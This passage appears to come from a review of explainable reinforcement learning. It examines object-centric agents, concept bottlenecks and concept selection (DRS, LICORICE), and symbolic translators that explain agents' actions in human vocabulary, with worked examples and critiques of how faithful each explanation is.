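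DLPWM describes the scene as a set of particles, each with separate codes for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. This separation is attractive for explanation because a sentence such as "the cube was to the left" would correspond to particular numbers in the policy's input. Ferraro and colleagues hoped the separation would also help the policy handle unfamiliar objects. They built a second task with cubes, rings and L-shaped blocks in three colours, trained the models on seven of the nine combinations of shape and colour, and kept the other two for testing.

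DLPWM modeled images well. On a measure of how different two pictures look, where lower is better, its reconstructed frames scored 0.038 on the cube task, against 0.050 for DreamerV3, and 0.064 against 0.096 on the two unfamiliar combinations. The two models were about equally good at predicting 15 steps ahead.

The policies trained on DLPWM performed worse than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach the cube in roughly the first 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it. This happened with both networks the team tried for combining information from the particles. The evidence is learning curves from two runs each, without final scores. The curves cover only the ordinary cube, so whether separate codes help a policy with unfamiliar objects remains untested.

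To find the cause, Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 moments when the arm touched the object. The object's codes for position, size and appearance should have stayed steady until contact, but they began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was only close. The team suspects that these disturbances, along with occasional swaps of identity between particles, corrupted the policy's input when it needed precision. An explanation drawn from the same codes would also be least reliable at these moments. It might give the cube's movement as the reason for closing the gripper when the cube had not yet moved.

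This diagnosis is plausible but still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to hold the object's codes steady until contact and then check whether the arm grasps better. The team proposes a milder change, giving the policy a running average of each particle's codes alongside the current values, but has not tried it.

Other results show that an agent with discovered objects can handle contact. Vakhitov and colleagues tested their agent, ObjectZero, on a block-lifting task in the same simulation software. It did slightly better than DreamerV3 and almost as well as EfficientZeroV2, the pixel-based agent they had adapted to build it. ObjectZero's object finder was trained beforehand and then kept fixed, whereas DLPWM kept changing while the policy learned. ObjectZero also plans ahead by searching through possible actions, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the results.

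Nishimoto and Matsubara report larger gains for their agent, STICA. On eight navigation tasks with many obstacles, it averaged 12.38 points against DreamerV3's 10.20, although DreamerV3 did clearly better on the simplest one. On a task that required pushing a particular block to a goal, STICA succeeded 33 per cent of the time and DreamerV3 16 per cent. But when the researchers removed STICA's parts one at a time on two of the navigation tasks, they found that the object-based world model alone added very little. Most of the improvement came from the networks that chose and evaluated actions, which were designed to attend selectively to the relevant slots.

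Those attention weights also provide a kind of explanation. Nishimoto and Matsubara coloured each slot's region by its weight, and in the network that estimated how good each situation was, almost all the weight fell on the target. They call the design "causality-aware", but specify that they mean dependence between slots and outputs, not causal inference. They did not remove a highly weighted object from the scene to see whether the action changed. Without that test, the coloured regions are open to the same doubts as a saliency map.

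### Names from annotated frames

A slot that holds the ball doesn't come with the label "ball", which a user needs. For *Learning to Explain* (IJCAI 2025), Ji, Li and colleagues had people mark and name the important things in a sample of game frames. They illustrate their aim with a frame from CoinRun, a platform game, although their experiments used Atari games. A saliency map of the frame highlights patches without naming them, and the concepts an agent invents for itself are scattered across the picture. In the ideal explanation, the hero, the dinosaur and the slime each have their own colour.

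Their agent, Concept-PPO, cuts the screen into square patches. It first gives low weights to patches that seem irrelevant, then links each remaining patch to named concepts such as "player", "ball" and "opponent". A separate network, trained beforehand on the annotated frames, supplies the labelling that a person would expect for each new frame. During training, the agent loses points for departing from that labelling as well as for playing badly. For a frame x, the probability of action a is:

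$$\Pr(a\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_c\gamma_c(x)\,\beta_{c,a}\Big)$$

The weight $\gamma_c(x)$ is the attention to concept c, averaged over the patches, and $\beta_{c,a}$ is how strongly that concept favours action a. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Ji and colleagues argue that the weights γ explain the policy faithfully because the policy uses them directly to choose an action.

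But the formula has no term for where on the screen a concept is. Concept-PPO scored 20.2 out of 21 in Pong, where the right move depends on the ball's position, so information about position must reach the action through differences in the size of the weights. The coloured patches show a user that the agent has labelled the ball and the paddles, but not how those weights made "up" better than "down".

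In the other five games, Concept-PPO scored between 18 and 76 per cent more than a standard agent, in five test episodes per game. Thirty people then judged its explanations in three games. They listed the things they thought mattered most in each game and, after watching videos, the things they thought the agent was looking at. The researchers kept the answers that more than half the participants gave, then divided the number of items on both lists by the number on either. The result was 1 in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* and 0.67 in *BattleZone*. More than 70 per cent of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and more than 80 per cent did in *BattleZone*.

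These scores measure agreement with human expectations. The annotators taught the network what people consider important, and other people then confirmed that it attended to those things. In *BattleZone*, where the score fell short, three-quarters of the participants considered the gun's cross hair important, but only 20 per cent thought the agent was looking at it. The annotators had not taught the agent a concept for the cross hair, so even if the agent had relied on it, it could not have reported doing so. Judging by the published answers, an ordinary gradient saliency map also scored 1 in Pong, so the method's only advantage there was that it named the regions it highlighted.

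### Positions measured from an anchor

Even with a perfect list of objects, the designer has to choose how to represent their positions. Most object-based agents receive absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. In the game *Asterix*, a cauldron worth points that is 5 pixels to the player's right has different coordinates on every platform, so the agent has to learn the same response separately for each one.

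Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measure everything from one object, the anchor, which is usually the one the player controls. They call this scheme ORCA. If object i has position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$, and the anchor has position $p^{\psi}$ and velocity $v^{\psi}$, the agent receives:

$$\Delta p^i=R\,(p^i-p^{\psi}),\qquad \Delta v^i=R\,(v^i-v^{\psi})$$

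The matrix R rotates the scene to match the direction the anchor is facing. The anchors in Atari games have no meaningful direction, so R changes nothing and the formula reduces to subtraction. If the ball in Pong is at (120, 70) and the agent's paddle is at (140, 90), the ball's position relative to the paddle is (−20, −20), which means 20 pixels to the left and 20 pixels higher. If the whole picture moves 8 pixels to the right, the absolute coordinates become (128, 70) and (148, 90), but the relative position is still (−20, −20).

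The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five runs per game. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and a human player's result is 1, then averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of extreme values. A transformer, a network that handles the objects as a set, scored 0.54 with absolute coordinates and 1.10 with relative ones, a version they call ORBiT. An agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69, better than the transformer given a clean list of objects in absolute coordinates. Switching to relative coordinates helped a simpler network less, raising its score from 0.62 to 0.77.

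Derstroff and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two networks to a few games. In Asterix, the transformer's average score rose from about 10,800 to 213,500. In Pong, the score fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because the agent needed to know where it was on the screen.

The team then tested the trained agents on changed games. When the whole picture was shifted, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50 per cent of its performance and the pixel agent lost 88 per cent. ORBiT was almost unaffected, because the subtraction cancels the shift. In ten games from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 30 per cent, the pixel agent 7 per cent and ORBiT 4 per cent.

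One of those changes hid the opponent's paddle in Pong. The score of the transformer with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −20, while ORBiT's rose from 13 to 14. The first agent could still see the ball and its own paddle, so it had evidently come to depend on information about the opponent. Relative coordinates did not help with every change. In Ms. Pac-Man, ORBiT's score dropped from 2,449 to 214 when the researchers switched to the second level, and the pixel agent's score also collapsed.

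ORBiT reads its objects from the console's memory, and these results all measure how well an agent plays. The study did not evaluate explanations, so anything it implies about them is an inference. One inference concerns the two imaginary paddle agents whose saliency maps would look the same, although one compared the ball with its paddle and the other checked both against fixed lines. An agent with relative coordinates receives the comparison as part of its input, so an explainer can cite "20 above the paddle" as something the agent was given. The coordinates do not show whether the agent used the comparison, and the decision is still made inside a neural network. If the list includes an object that never moves, the agent can also work out fixed positions, because subtracting that object's relative position from another's gives the distance between the two.

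The researchers also chose each anchor by hand, and ORBiT's performance depended on the choice. In a chasing game called Tag, ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, about the same as the 1.8 catches made by the transformer with absolute coordinates.

Combining relative coordinates with discovered objects would add another risk, because the method relies on the agent always being able to locate its anchor. If the paddle is the anchor, an error in its position shifts the coordinates of every other object, whereas with absolute coordinates the same error affects one entry on the list. In *Skiing*, where Grandien and colleagues' object finder misidentified trees as the player, such an agent could measure every object's position from a tree.

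## Which concepts an agent needs: selecting them by their effect on decisions

Even if an agent has a perfect list of objects, someone must decide which facts about them it may use. The rules that Grandien and colleagues extracted from their Pong agent played well with a short list of relations picked by people, and badly with the full list. Picking concepts by hand takes expertise and repeated training runs, and doesn't guarantee that the chosen concepts are enough. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes an algorithm that selects them using the agent's Q-values.

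Their agents have a concept bottleneck, so they choose an action in two steps. A concept predictor g turns the state s into answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the door open?", and a policy f turns the answers into an action:

$$\pi(s)=f(g(s))$$

If two states get the same answers, the policy has to treat them alike.

### Confusing two states

Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. In MiniGrid, one of their test games, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. If two situations differ only in whether the door is open, the agent should walk through in one and unlock the door in the other. Without the concept "door open", it would have to do the same thing in both.

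To measure how costly such a confusion could be, they compare the Q-values of the two states. The Q-distance is the largest difference for any action:

$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a\left|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\right|$$

The abstraction error of a set of concepts, written ε, is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the concepts fail to tell apart:

$$\epsilon(g)=\max_{s,s':\;g(s)=g(s')}D_{s,s'}$$

A known theorem turns this number into a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied agents that treat similar states as one. If V*(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy, and V_c(s) is its value under the best policy that sees only the concepts, then:

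$$V^{*}(s)-V_c(s)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the proof, merging states can introduce an error of up to ε/(1−γ) in a Q-value, because small errors at later steps add up. An agent that compares two actions may overrate one and underrate the other, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) in value from a single choice. It may make such a choice at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1−γ)².

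Q-distance is a stricter test than the verbal definition, because two states can be far apart by this measure and still have the same best action. In the invented game used to compare saliency scores, the states with and without the displayed score have a Q-distance of 1, although the agent should move up in both. A concept can therefore reduce the abstraction error without affecting any decision, and an explanation that cited it would include something irrelevant to the choice. Raman and colleagues accept this because their guarantee requires the stricter condition.

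### Four squares in a ring

The paper's example has four squares in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on square 1 or 3, and nothing on square 2 or 4. It may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". The paper gives no discount factor, but its results fit γ = 0.9.

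An agent that could see the numbers would stay on square 1 or 3 forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From square 2 or 4 it would move to square 1 or 3 and stay there, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving square 1 for a neighbour is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and waiting a step on square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The last two columns of the table give the value of starting on each square for an agent that has only the named concept.

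| Square | Reward | Q of staying | Q of moving | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The concept "even" groups square 1 with 3 and square 2 with 4. The two squares in each pair have identical Q-values, so ε = 0. The agent stays on odd squares and moves on even ones without losing any expected return.

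"Divisible by 3" separates square 3 from the other three squares, which it groups together. Within that group, squares 1 and 2 differ most in the value of staying, so ε = 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The agent must take the same action on squares 1, 2 and 4. Staying would leave it stuck on 2 or 4 forever, so its best choice is to keep moving in one direction, such as right, until it reaches square 3. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from square 1 and 0 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 from square 4. The average over all four squares is 36.29 / 4 = 9.07, which Raman and colleagues round to 9.1.

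No square loses more than 0.9, but the bound allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380 in a game where no state is worth more than 10. Abel and colleagues note that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, it is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.05 at γ = 0.9, or below 0.005 at γ = 0.99, a common setting for video games. The theorem is a good reason to look for concepts with a small abstraction error, but it can't predict how well an agent will play unless that error is almost zero.

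### Searching a long list

One can check two concepts by hand, but this study has 228 candidate concepts for Pong, too many to train an agent on every possible subset. Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), solves a related problem that is manageable in practice.

DRS starts with an agent trained without concepts and records 200,000 steps of its play. A separate network estimates the Q-values. DRS then groups recorded states that have the same value for every candidate concept, because no subset of the concepts could separate them. In Pong this left only 1,951 groups, although 228 yes-or-no concepts could in theory produce 2²²⁸ combinations. For every pair of groups, DRS computes the Q-distance and checks whether the agent chose different actions. An optimisation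 program then picks a limited number of concepts that minimise the total Q-distance between the groups they fail to separate. These concepts must also separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs in which the agent acted differently, and DRS lowers this figure if no subset can reach it. Estimating the Q-values takes up to ten minutes, and choosing the concepts takes less than ten more.

The abstraction error depends only on the worst pair, so it can rank concept sets differently from the total. Suppose concept set A leaves one pair unseparated at a distance of 5, and concept set B leaves six pairs unseparated, each at a distance of 1. A has the smaller total, 5 against 6, but B has the smaller abstraction error, 1 against 5. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error if it separates pairs strictly in order of distance and drops the 75 per cent rule. In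 their experiments they did neither, because strict ordering made the CartPole agent play worse, so the proof does not cover the agents they tested.

The Q-values are estimates too. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the abstraction error of the chosen set rises by at most 4δ. In MiniGrid, DRS still selected good concepts when the original agent had trained for only 100,000 steps.

### Games, a simulated patient and photographs of birds

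The team tested DRS on five tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing are games. In Glucose, the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Glucose is the only medical task and involves no real patients, although the abstract refers to "real-world healthcare environments". The concepts are thresholds on measured features, such as "ball velocity below −1". DRS could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts, or 3 of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid.

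The rival methods could keep the same number of concepts as DRS. One picked concepts at random, and another preferred concepts that are true about half the time. A greedy method preferred concepts that split the states into groups within which Q-values vary least. With perfect concept values and six runs per method, DRS scored 159 per cent higher than the best rival in CartPole, 44 per cent in Glucose, 28 per cent in MiniGrid and 5 per cent in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong.

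Large percentages can accompany low scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect, no CartPole agent with only two concepts scored above 38. With three concepts, the score reached 77 when the predictors were 95 per cent accurate, but stayed at or below 43 when they were 85 per cent accurate.

When neural networks had to predict the concepts from the screen, DRS did at least as well as the other methods in all four games, including Pong. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts it chose for Pong cope better with uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the networks gave the agent graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The score for "ball velocity below −1" can also indicate how far below −1 the velocity is, so an agent with imperfect predictors may receive more information than one given perfect yes-or-no answers, and more than the concept's name describes.

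In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which the other methods ignored. The fourth is redundant, because it must be true if the other three are false. DRS kept one concept for the row of the key and none for its column, so an explanation of the resulting agent's actions could never include "the key was two columns to the left", even if a human player would think of that first.

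Raman and colleagues also report that DRS recovers concept sets chosen by hand, but the set they tested came from a filtering rule, not from experts. They used a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as wing colour, of which most researchers use the same 112. DRS picked those 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6 per cent of the accuracy of the full 112. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) produced the set by giving every photograph of a species the majority answer for that species, then dropping any attribute that fewer than ten species had. The method that prefers concepts true about half the time found the same set. The task involves no sequence of actions, so it can't show whether DRS would agree with a person who knows what matters in a game.

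### Errors in the concepts

A well-chosen concept helps only if the agent predicts its value correctly. Suppose the concept predictor in the ring labels square 2 as odd and the other three squares correctly. Squares 1, 2 and 3 now look the same to the agent, and the abstraction error rises from 0 to 1.9. An agent that had learned to stay on odd squares would stay on square 2 forever and earn nothing, when it could have earned 9.

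Raman and colleagues prove that, for any selection of concepts, prediction errors can make the abstraction error as large as possible. An adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips the prediction for every concept that distinguishes it from the other. The two states then look identical, which produces the maximum error. Each predictor is wrong in only one state, so this can happen even when the predictors are very accurate.

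A variant called DRS-log is meant for errors that occur at random. If a concept differs between two states and its predictor has accuracy δ, the two predictions will still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability δ² + (1−δ)². That is 0.905 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.745 at 85 per cent. DRS-log therefore gives credit when more than one concept separates the same important states. If two concepts with 85 per cent accuracy both differ between a pair of states, the predictions for at least one of them will differ with probability 1 − 0.255² = 0.935.

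That calculation assumes independent errors, but several concepts can fail together, such as when an object finder loses track of two boxers in a clinch. Real errors lie somewhere between random errors and those an adversary would choose.

### How many labels a person must supply

Someone also has to supply the correct concept values that the predictor learns from. DRS doesn't reduce this work, because it needs the values of all the candidate concepts before it can discard any. Earlier agents with a concept bottleneck needed a label for every state they visited in training. In the tests reported in *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), such an agent used between 1 and 15 million labels per game.

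The training method LICORICE reduces the number of concept labels it needs in three ways. First, it spreads the labelling over several rounds, because the agent meets different situations as it becomes more skilled. Between rounds, it freezes the concept predictor and trains the policy. Second, it keeps only a random 2 to 10 per cent of the states the agent passes through, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Third, it selects for labelling the remaining states on which several concept predictors disagree most. If three of five predictors predict that a door is open and two that it is shut, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

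The agents earned 99 to 100 per cent of the reward of an agent trained on the true concept values, using 300 labels in each of two grid games, 500 in CartPole, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. One label covers a whole screen, so 300 labels for a grid game with 12 concepts amount to 3,600 values. In CartPole, the best alternative with the same number of labels earned 36 per cent. Each of the three measures mattered most in a different game. For example, reward in CartPole fell to 53 per cent when all the labelling took place in one round, and reward in one grid game fell to 58 per cent without selection by disagreement.

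The labels in these experiments came from the games' source code or memory, so the results measure how many correct labels the method needs but not how human annotators' mistakes would affect it. When the language model GPT-4o labelled the screens, the agents earned 83 and 88 per cent in the grid games and less than 25 per cent in the other three. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

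Good play is no evidence that the concept values in an agent's explanation are correct. In Pong, with 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99 per cent of the maximum reward although 65 per cent of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, 24 per cent were still wrong. Many of these errors may have been near misses that hardly affect play, because the test counted a value as wrong unless it matched exactly, among 88 to 704 possibilities.

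### Correcting a concept during play

A bottleneck lets a person overrule a concept value while the agent is running. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur. She can change that value and let the model recompute its diagnosis. The same intervention can test an explanation. Ye and colleagues show two scenes from a grid game in which changing "door open" was enough to change the agent's action.

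*Prism* (2026) tested the concepts of a Go-playing agent by replacing the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a given concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. For most of the others, the win rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. The test identifies situations in which a good move matters. It is weaker evidence about whether the concept is the right description of those situations, because random moves in critical positions would hurt any player.

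Raman and colleagues expected corrections to help most when the concepts are relevant to decisions. In every game except CartPole, they deliberately undertrained the policies and the concept predictors. They then replaced a random half of the concept values with the true ones to simulate a human user who makes no mistakes. After correction, DRS scored 87 per cent higher than the best alternative in MiniGrid, 40 per cent in CartPole, 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing. These figures compare final scores, and DRS was already ahead before correction. In CartPole, correcting half the values improved the DRS agent's own score by only 7 per cent, and correcting three-quarters improved it by 30 per cent, so most of its lead there came from better concepts rather than a better response to correction.

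A correction can also make the agent's actions worse. Suppose a predictor always places the ball 3 pixels too low. A policy trained on its output learns to aim 3 pixels above the reported position. If a person enters the true position, the paddle goes 3 pixels too high. When Ye and colleagues simulated corrections, the reward rose. But their test was unlikely to reveal this problem, because they corrected random errors that they had added after training, and the policy had never learned to compensate for those.

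Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe the same danger in models that identify birds. If the score for "curved beak" responds to the species' overall appearance, the rest of the model learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the model still treats the new number as evidence of the species. They tested whether the scores respond to the right part of the bird, but did not test corrections directly. In a model that computed each score from a small patch of the photograph, scores for the body, wings and tail often relied on the head. In another common design, covering the relevant part barely changed the score.

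### Good actions and true reasons

DRS cannot distinguish a true reason from a concept that reliably accompanies it. The abstraction error depends only on which states the concepts separate, so two concepts that always agree in the recorded play get the same score. If someone paints squares 1 and 3 of the ring red, "red" separates the same squares as "even", so its abstraction error is also 0 and an agent that uses it also averages 9.5.

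Then someone moves the paint to squares 2 and 4 but leaves the rewards where they were. The agent that stays on red squares now earns nothing if it starts on square 2 or 4, and if it starts on square 1 or 3, it earns 1, steps onto a red square and stays there. Its average falls from 9.5 to 0.5, while the agent that uses "even" is unaffected. Games naturally contain cues like this paint. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position instead of the ball's.

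The explanation "it stayed because the square was red" would be faithful to the agent in both cases, because the colour did determine the action, but it would be wrong about why staying was rewarded. Koh and colleagues accept this as a feature of concept bottlenecks. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model can use it to predict arthritis, and correcting the value for swelling can improve the prediction. Their interventions change the model's concept values, not the patient. That is enough for accurate predictions, but a user who asks why an action was right needs the concept that the reward depends on.

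The abstraction error could distinguish "red" from "even" if the recorded states included some in which the two concepts disagree. If DRS sampled the ring both before and after the repainting, "red" would group the old square 1 with the new square 2, and its abstraction error would rise to at least 1.9, while the error for "even" would stay at 0. But DRS samples states from the trained agent's play, which seldom includes unfamiliar situations. This also makes the search through Pong's 228 concepts fast, because only 1,951 combinations came up. To obtain the missing states, a researcher would have to edit the game, as Atrey and colleagues did when they moved the tunnel in Breakout.

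## Explaining an agent in its user's vocabulary

An agent with a concept bottleneck can cite only the concepts its designers chose before training. Most agents have no such layer, and users may think about the task in terms the designers never considered. Researchers disagree about how to explain these agents. Some build human concepts into the agent, so that an explanation's words correspond to something the agent used. Others leave the agent unchanged and add a separate program that describes its choices in the user's words.

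### The argument for a translator

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that every AI system needs an interface made of symbols, meaning named things and facts such as "ladder" or "holding the key". In their view, people need these symbols whether or not the system needs them for its own reasoning. If a system shares only something such as a video or a saliency map, the user has to work out what matters in it. They consider that mental load intolerable when a task involves a long series of decisions. They add that people invent names even for things they learn by practice, such as moves in basketball.

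A learning system may form its own abstractions, but it forms them to work efficiently, so there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. The vocabulary therefore has to come from people, and someone has to connect each word to the data the system works with, a step called grounding. Grounding is always imperfect. For example, a classifier trained to detect "next to the skull" will sometimes be wrong. The vocabulary will usually be incomplete too, so the system should be able to detect that a word is missing and ask for it. If the system is better at the task than any human, the word may not exist yet, and the system would have to teach the user a new concept.

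This is a good argument about comprehensibility, but it doesn't show that the explanations would be faithful. A translator could produce sentences that suit the user but have nothing to do with how the agent chose its action. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved a "symbolic persona" of this kind to communicate with one another. The human case shows the same problem, since people sometimes sincerely give reasons that did not produce their actions.

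### Why not walk through the skull?

Members of the same research group had already built a system that answers "why not?" questions. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to climb down, jump over a skull and take a key, and a user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system runs the user's plan in the agent's model of the game, which can be a simulator or a learned network that predicts the result of each action. The plan fails at the skull, and the system must explain the failure in terms the user knows.

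The vocabulary is a list of facts that are true or false in each state, such as "on a ladder". For every fact, the team collects states where it is true and states where it is false, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The translator looks for a missing precondition, a fact that must be true for the action to work. It starts with the facts that were false when the action failed. Then it samples nearby states in which the action works and removes any fact that is false in one of them, because the action works without it. The table shows the search on invented states.

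| False when "move left" failed | First state where it works | Second state where it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | True | True | Kept |
| On the top platform | True | False | Struck out |
| Holding the key | False | False | Struck out |

The explanation is that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on its left. If the search rules out every fact, the vocabulary lacks a word needed for the explanation, and the translator reports this instead of giving a poor explanation.

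A fact can also survive the search by luck, because it happens to be true almost everywhere. The translator therefore attaches a probability to each explanation. Suppose the probability that a fact is a precondition starts at p, and the fact is true in a share f of all states. If the classifiers never err and the fact is true in n sampled states where the action works, the probability becomes:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f^{\,n}}$$

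With p = 0.5, a fact that is true in half of all states reaches a probability of 0.97 after five samples, but one that is true in 99.9 per cent of states reaches only 0.52 after a hundred. In the tests, the lowest probability for a correct explanation, 0.511, was likewise for a very common fact, in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The translator still chose the right fact because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples.

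If the user's plan would work but cost more, the translator looks for facts that make its steps expensive. It tries an action a in many states where a set of facts C is true and keeps the lowest cost it finds:

$$\text{cost}_{\min}(C,a)=\min\{\text{cost}(s,a): \text{every fact in } C \text{ is true in } s\}$$

It can then tell the user that the action costs at least this much in such a situation. The team tested this on *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, a push from a pink cell costs 10 instead of 1. Suppose the agent's route costs 15 and the user's route includes two pushes from pink cells. Those two pushes alone cost at least 20, so the explanation can leave out the other steps.

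The translator found the correct fact in every test. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers themselves wrote ten facts for each of two screens. For *Sokoban*, they asked students to play and then describe what mattered. Seven students produced 38 concepts for the version with pink cells. The team used 32 of them, after writing a script to find examples of each. The classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate in both games, which is probably easier to achieve from a clean game screen than from camera images.

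Other students then judged the explanations. Nineteen out of 20 preferred the missing precondition to a shorter message that only identified the failed action, and 16 out of 20 preferred the explanation of costs to a list of what each step cost. In another test, people played a version of *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. Whenever they tried a forbidden push, they got either the missing precondition or a saliency map that marked the switch among other things. The 23 people who got the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who got the map. This supports the argument that words save people effort, since the precondition stated the rule and the map only showed where to look.

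The researchers produced the failing plans, and both plans in *Sokoban*, by playing the games themselves, so the experiments show that the translator can recover rules of the game. They don't test whether the explanation is true of an agent. An agent trained by trial and error might have learned to jump at a certain spot on the floor, regardless of the skull. If someone moved the skull, the agent would jump at the old spot and walk into the skull. The explanation that moving left requires a clear path would still correctly describe the game, but not the agent's reason.

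The method also assumes that the agent makes sound decisions given its model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could switch to the user's plan if that plan is at least as good as the agent's. That is sensible for planning, but the translator still can't explain to a user why the agent made a mistake.

### Sentences that reward the agent

A translator can influence the agent more if the agent also learns from it. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) trains a network to match moves with sentences, and uses the sentences to reward the agent in training and to explain its moves to people afterwards.

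They define a concept more narrowly than Sreedharan and colleagues do. A concept must be part of human knowledge of the task, apply to many situations and relate to the goal. In chess, "king safety" is a concept, but "knight on A4" is not, because it has no stated connection with winning. "Higher Q-value" doesn't qualify either, although an expert could translate it into "captures a queen". The definition also rules out facts like "skull on the left", which Sreedharan and colleagues' translator depends on.

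Their network turns a move (the states before and after it) into a list of numbers, and turns a sentence into another list of the same length. Training adjusts the lists so that a move is close to the sentence that describes it and far from other sentences. If $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the two lists for example i, and $y_i$ is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, the network minimises:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert s_i-e_i\rVert-y_i\right)^2$$

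A matching pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.09 to the sum before averaging, while a mismatched pair at the same distance adds 0.49, so training mostly pushes the mismatched pair apart. To explain a new move, the program picks the closest sentence from a fixed set. The set has nine sentences for *Connect 4*, in which players drop tokens into columns to line up four, and 13 for *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. A typical *Connect 4* explanation is that column 4 is a good move because it gives control of the centre and makes three in a row.

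The network picked the right sentence almost every time in *Lunar Lander* and about 86 per cent of the time in *Connect 4*, where it had most trouble recognising moves that block an opponent's win. Das and colleagues took the training examples from an expert agent's games and labelled them with formulas that define each concept exactly, so in these two games the formulas alone could have chosen the sentences. The network would be more useful in a task where nobody can write such formulas, but the team did not test it on one.

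During training, the agent earned extra reward whenever the network matched its move with a meaningful concept. The agent used MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model. In *Connect 4*, it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach the same win rate as an agent rewarded only for the result, according to the paper's text, although a caption gives the saving as about 200 training steps. In *Lunar Lander*, it learned about as fast as an agent with a reward function written by experts, which was to be expected because the team had derived the concepts from that function. The network determined only when the agent received extra reward, and the size of each reward came from experts or from trial and error.

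Das and colleagues then tested whether the sentences helped people play. Participants played three scored games, watched a trained agent with one kind of explanation or none, and played three more, and the researchers measured how much their reward per move improved. In *Connect 4*, with 75 people in five groups, those who read the concept sentences improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's move, or the move with its numerical value compared with the alternatives. They improved about as much as people who got sentences chosen by the exact formulas, so the network's mistakes had little effect.

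In *Lunar Lander*, with 105 people in seven groups, the full sentences did not help. Nearly every engine firing slows the craft, reduces its tilt and brings it closer to the centre, so the explanation listed much the same reasons at every step. People improved significantly only when the researchers shortened the explanations. They removed reasons that were not urgent, such as correcting the craft's position when it was already near the centre, and combined repetitive steps into one instruction, such as alternating the side engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. An expert set the urgency thresholds by hand after studying the agent's flights.

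These results make the sentences a good teaching aid, but they measure how well people play, not how well people understand the agent. The network that picks a sentence doesn't use the agent's internal state, so a player who dropped tokens at random would get the same sentence for the same move. An agent might play column 4 because its search found a win six moves later, and the user would still read that it played there to control the centre. Rewarding the agent for these concepts makes them more likely to have influenced its training, but the published experiments do not test whether they influence a particular move.

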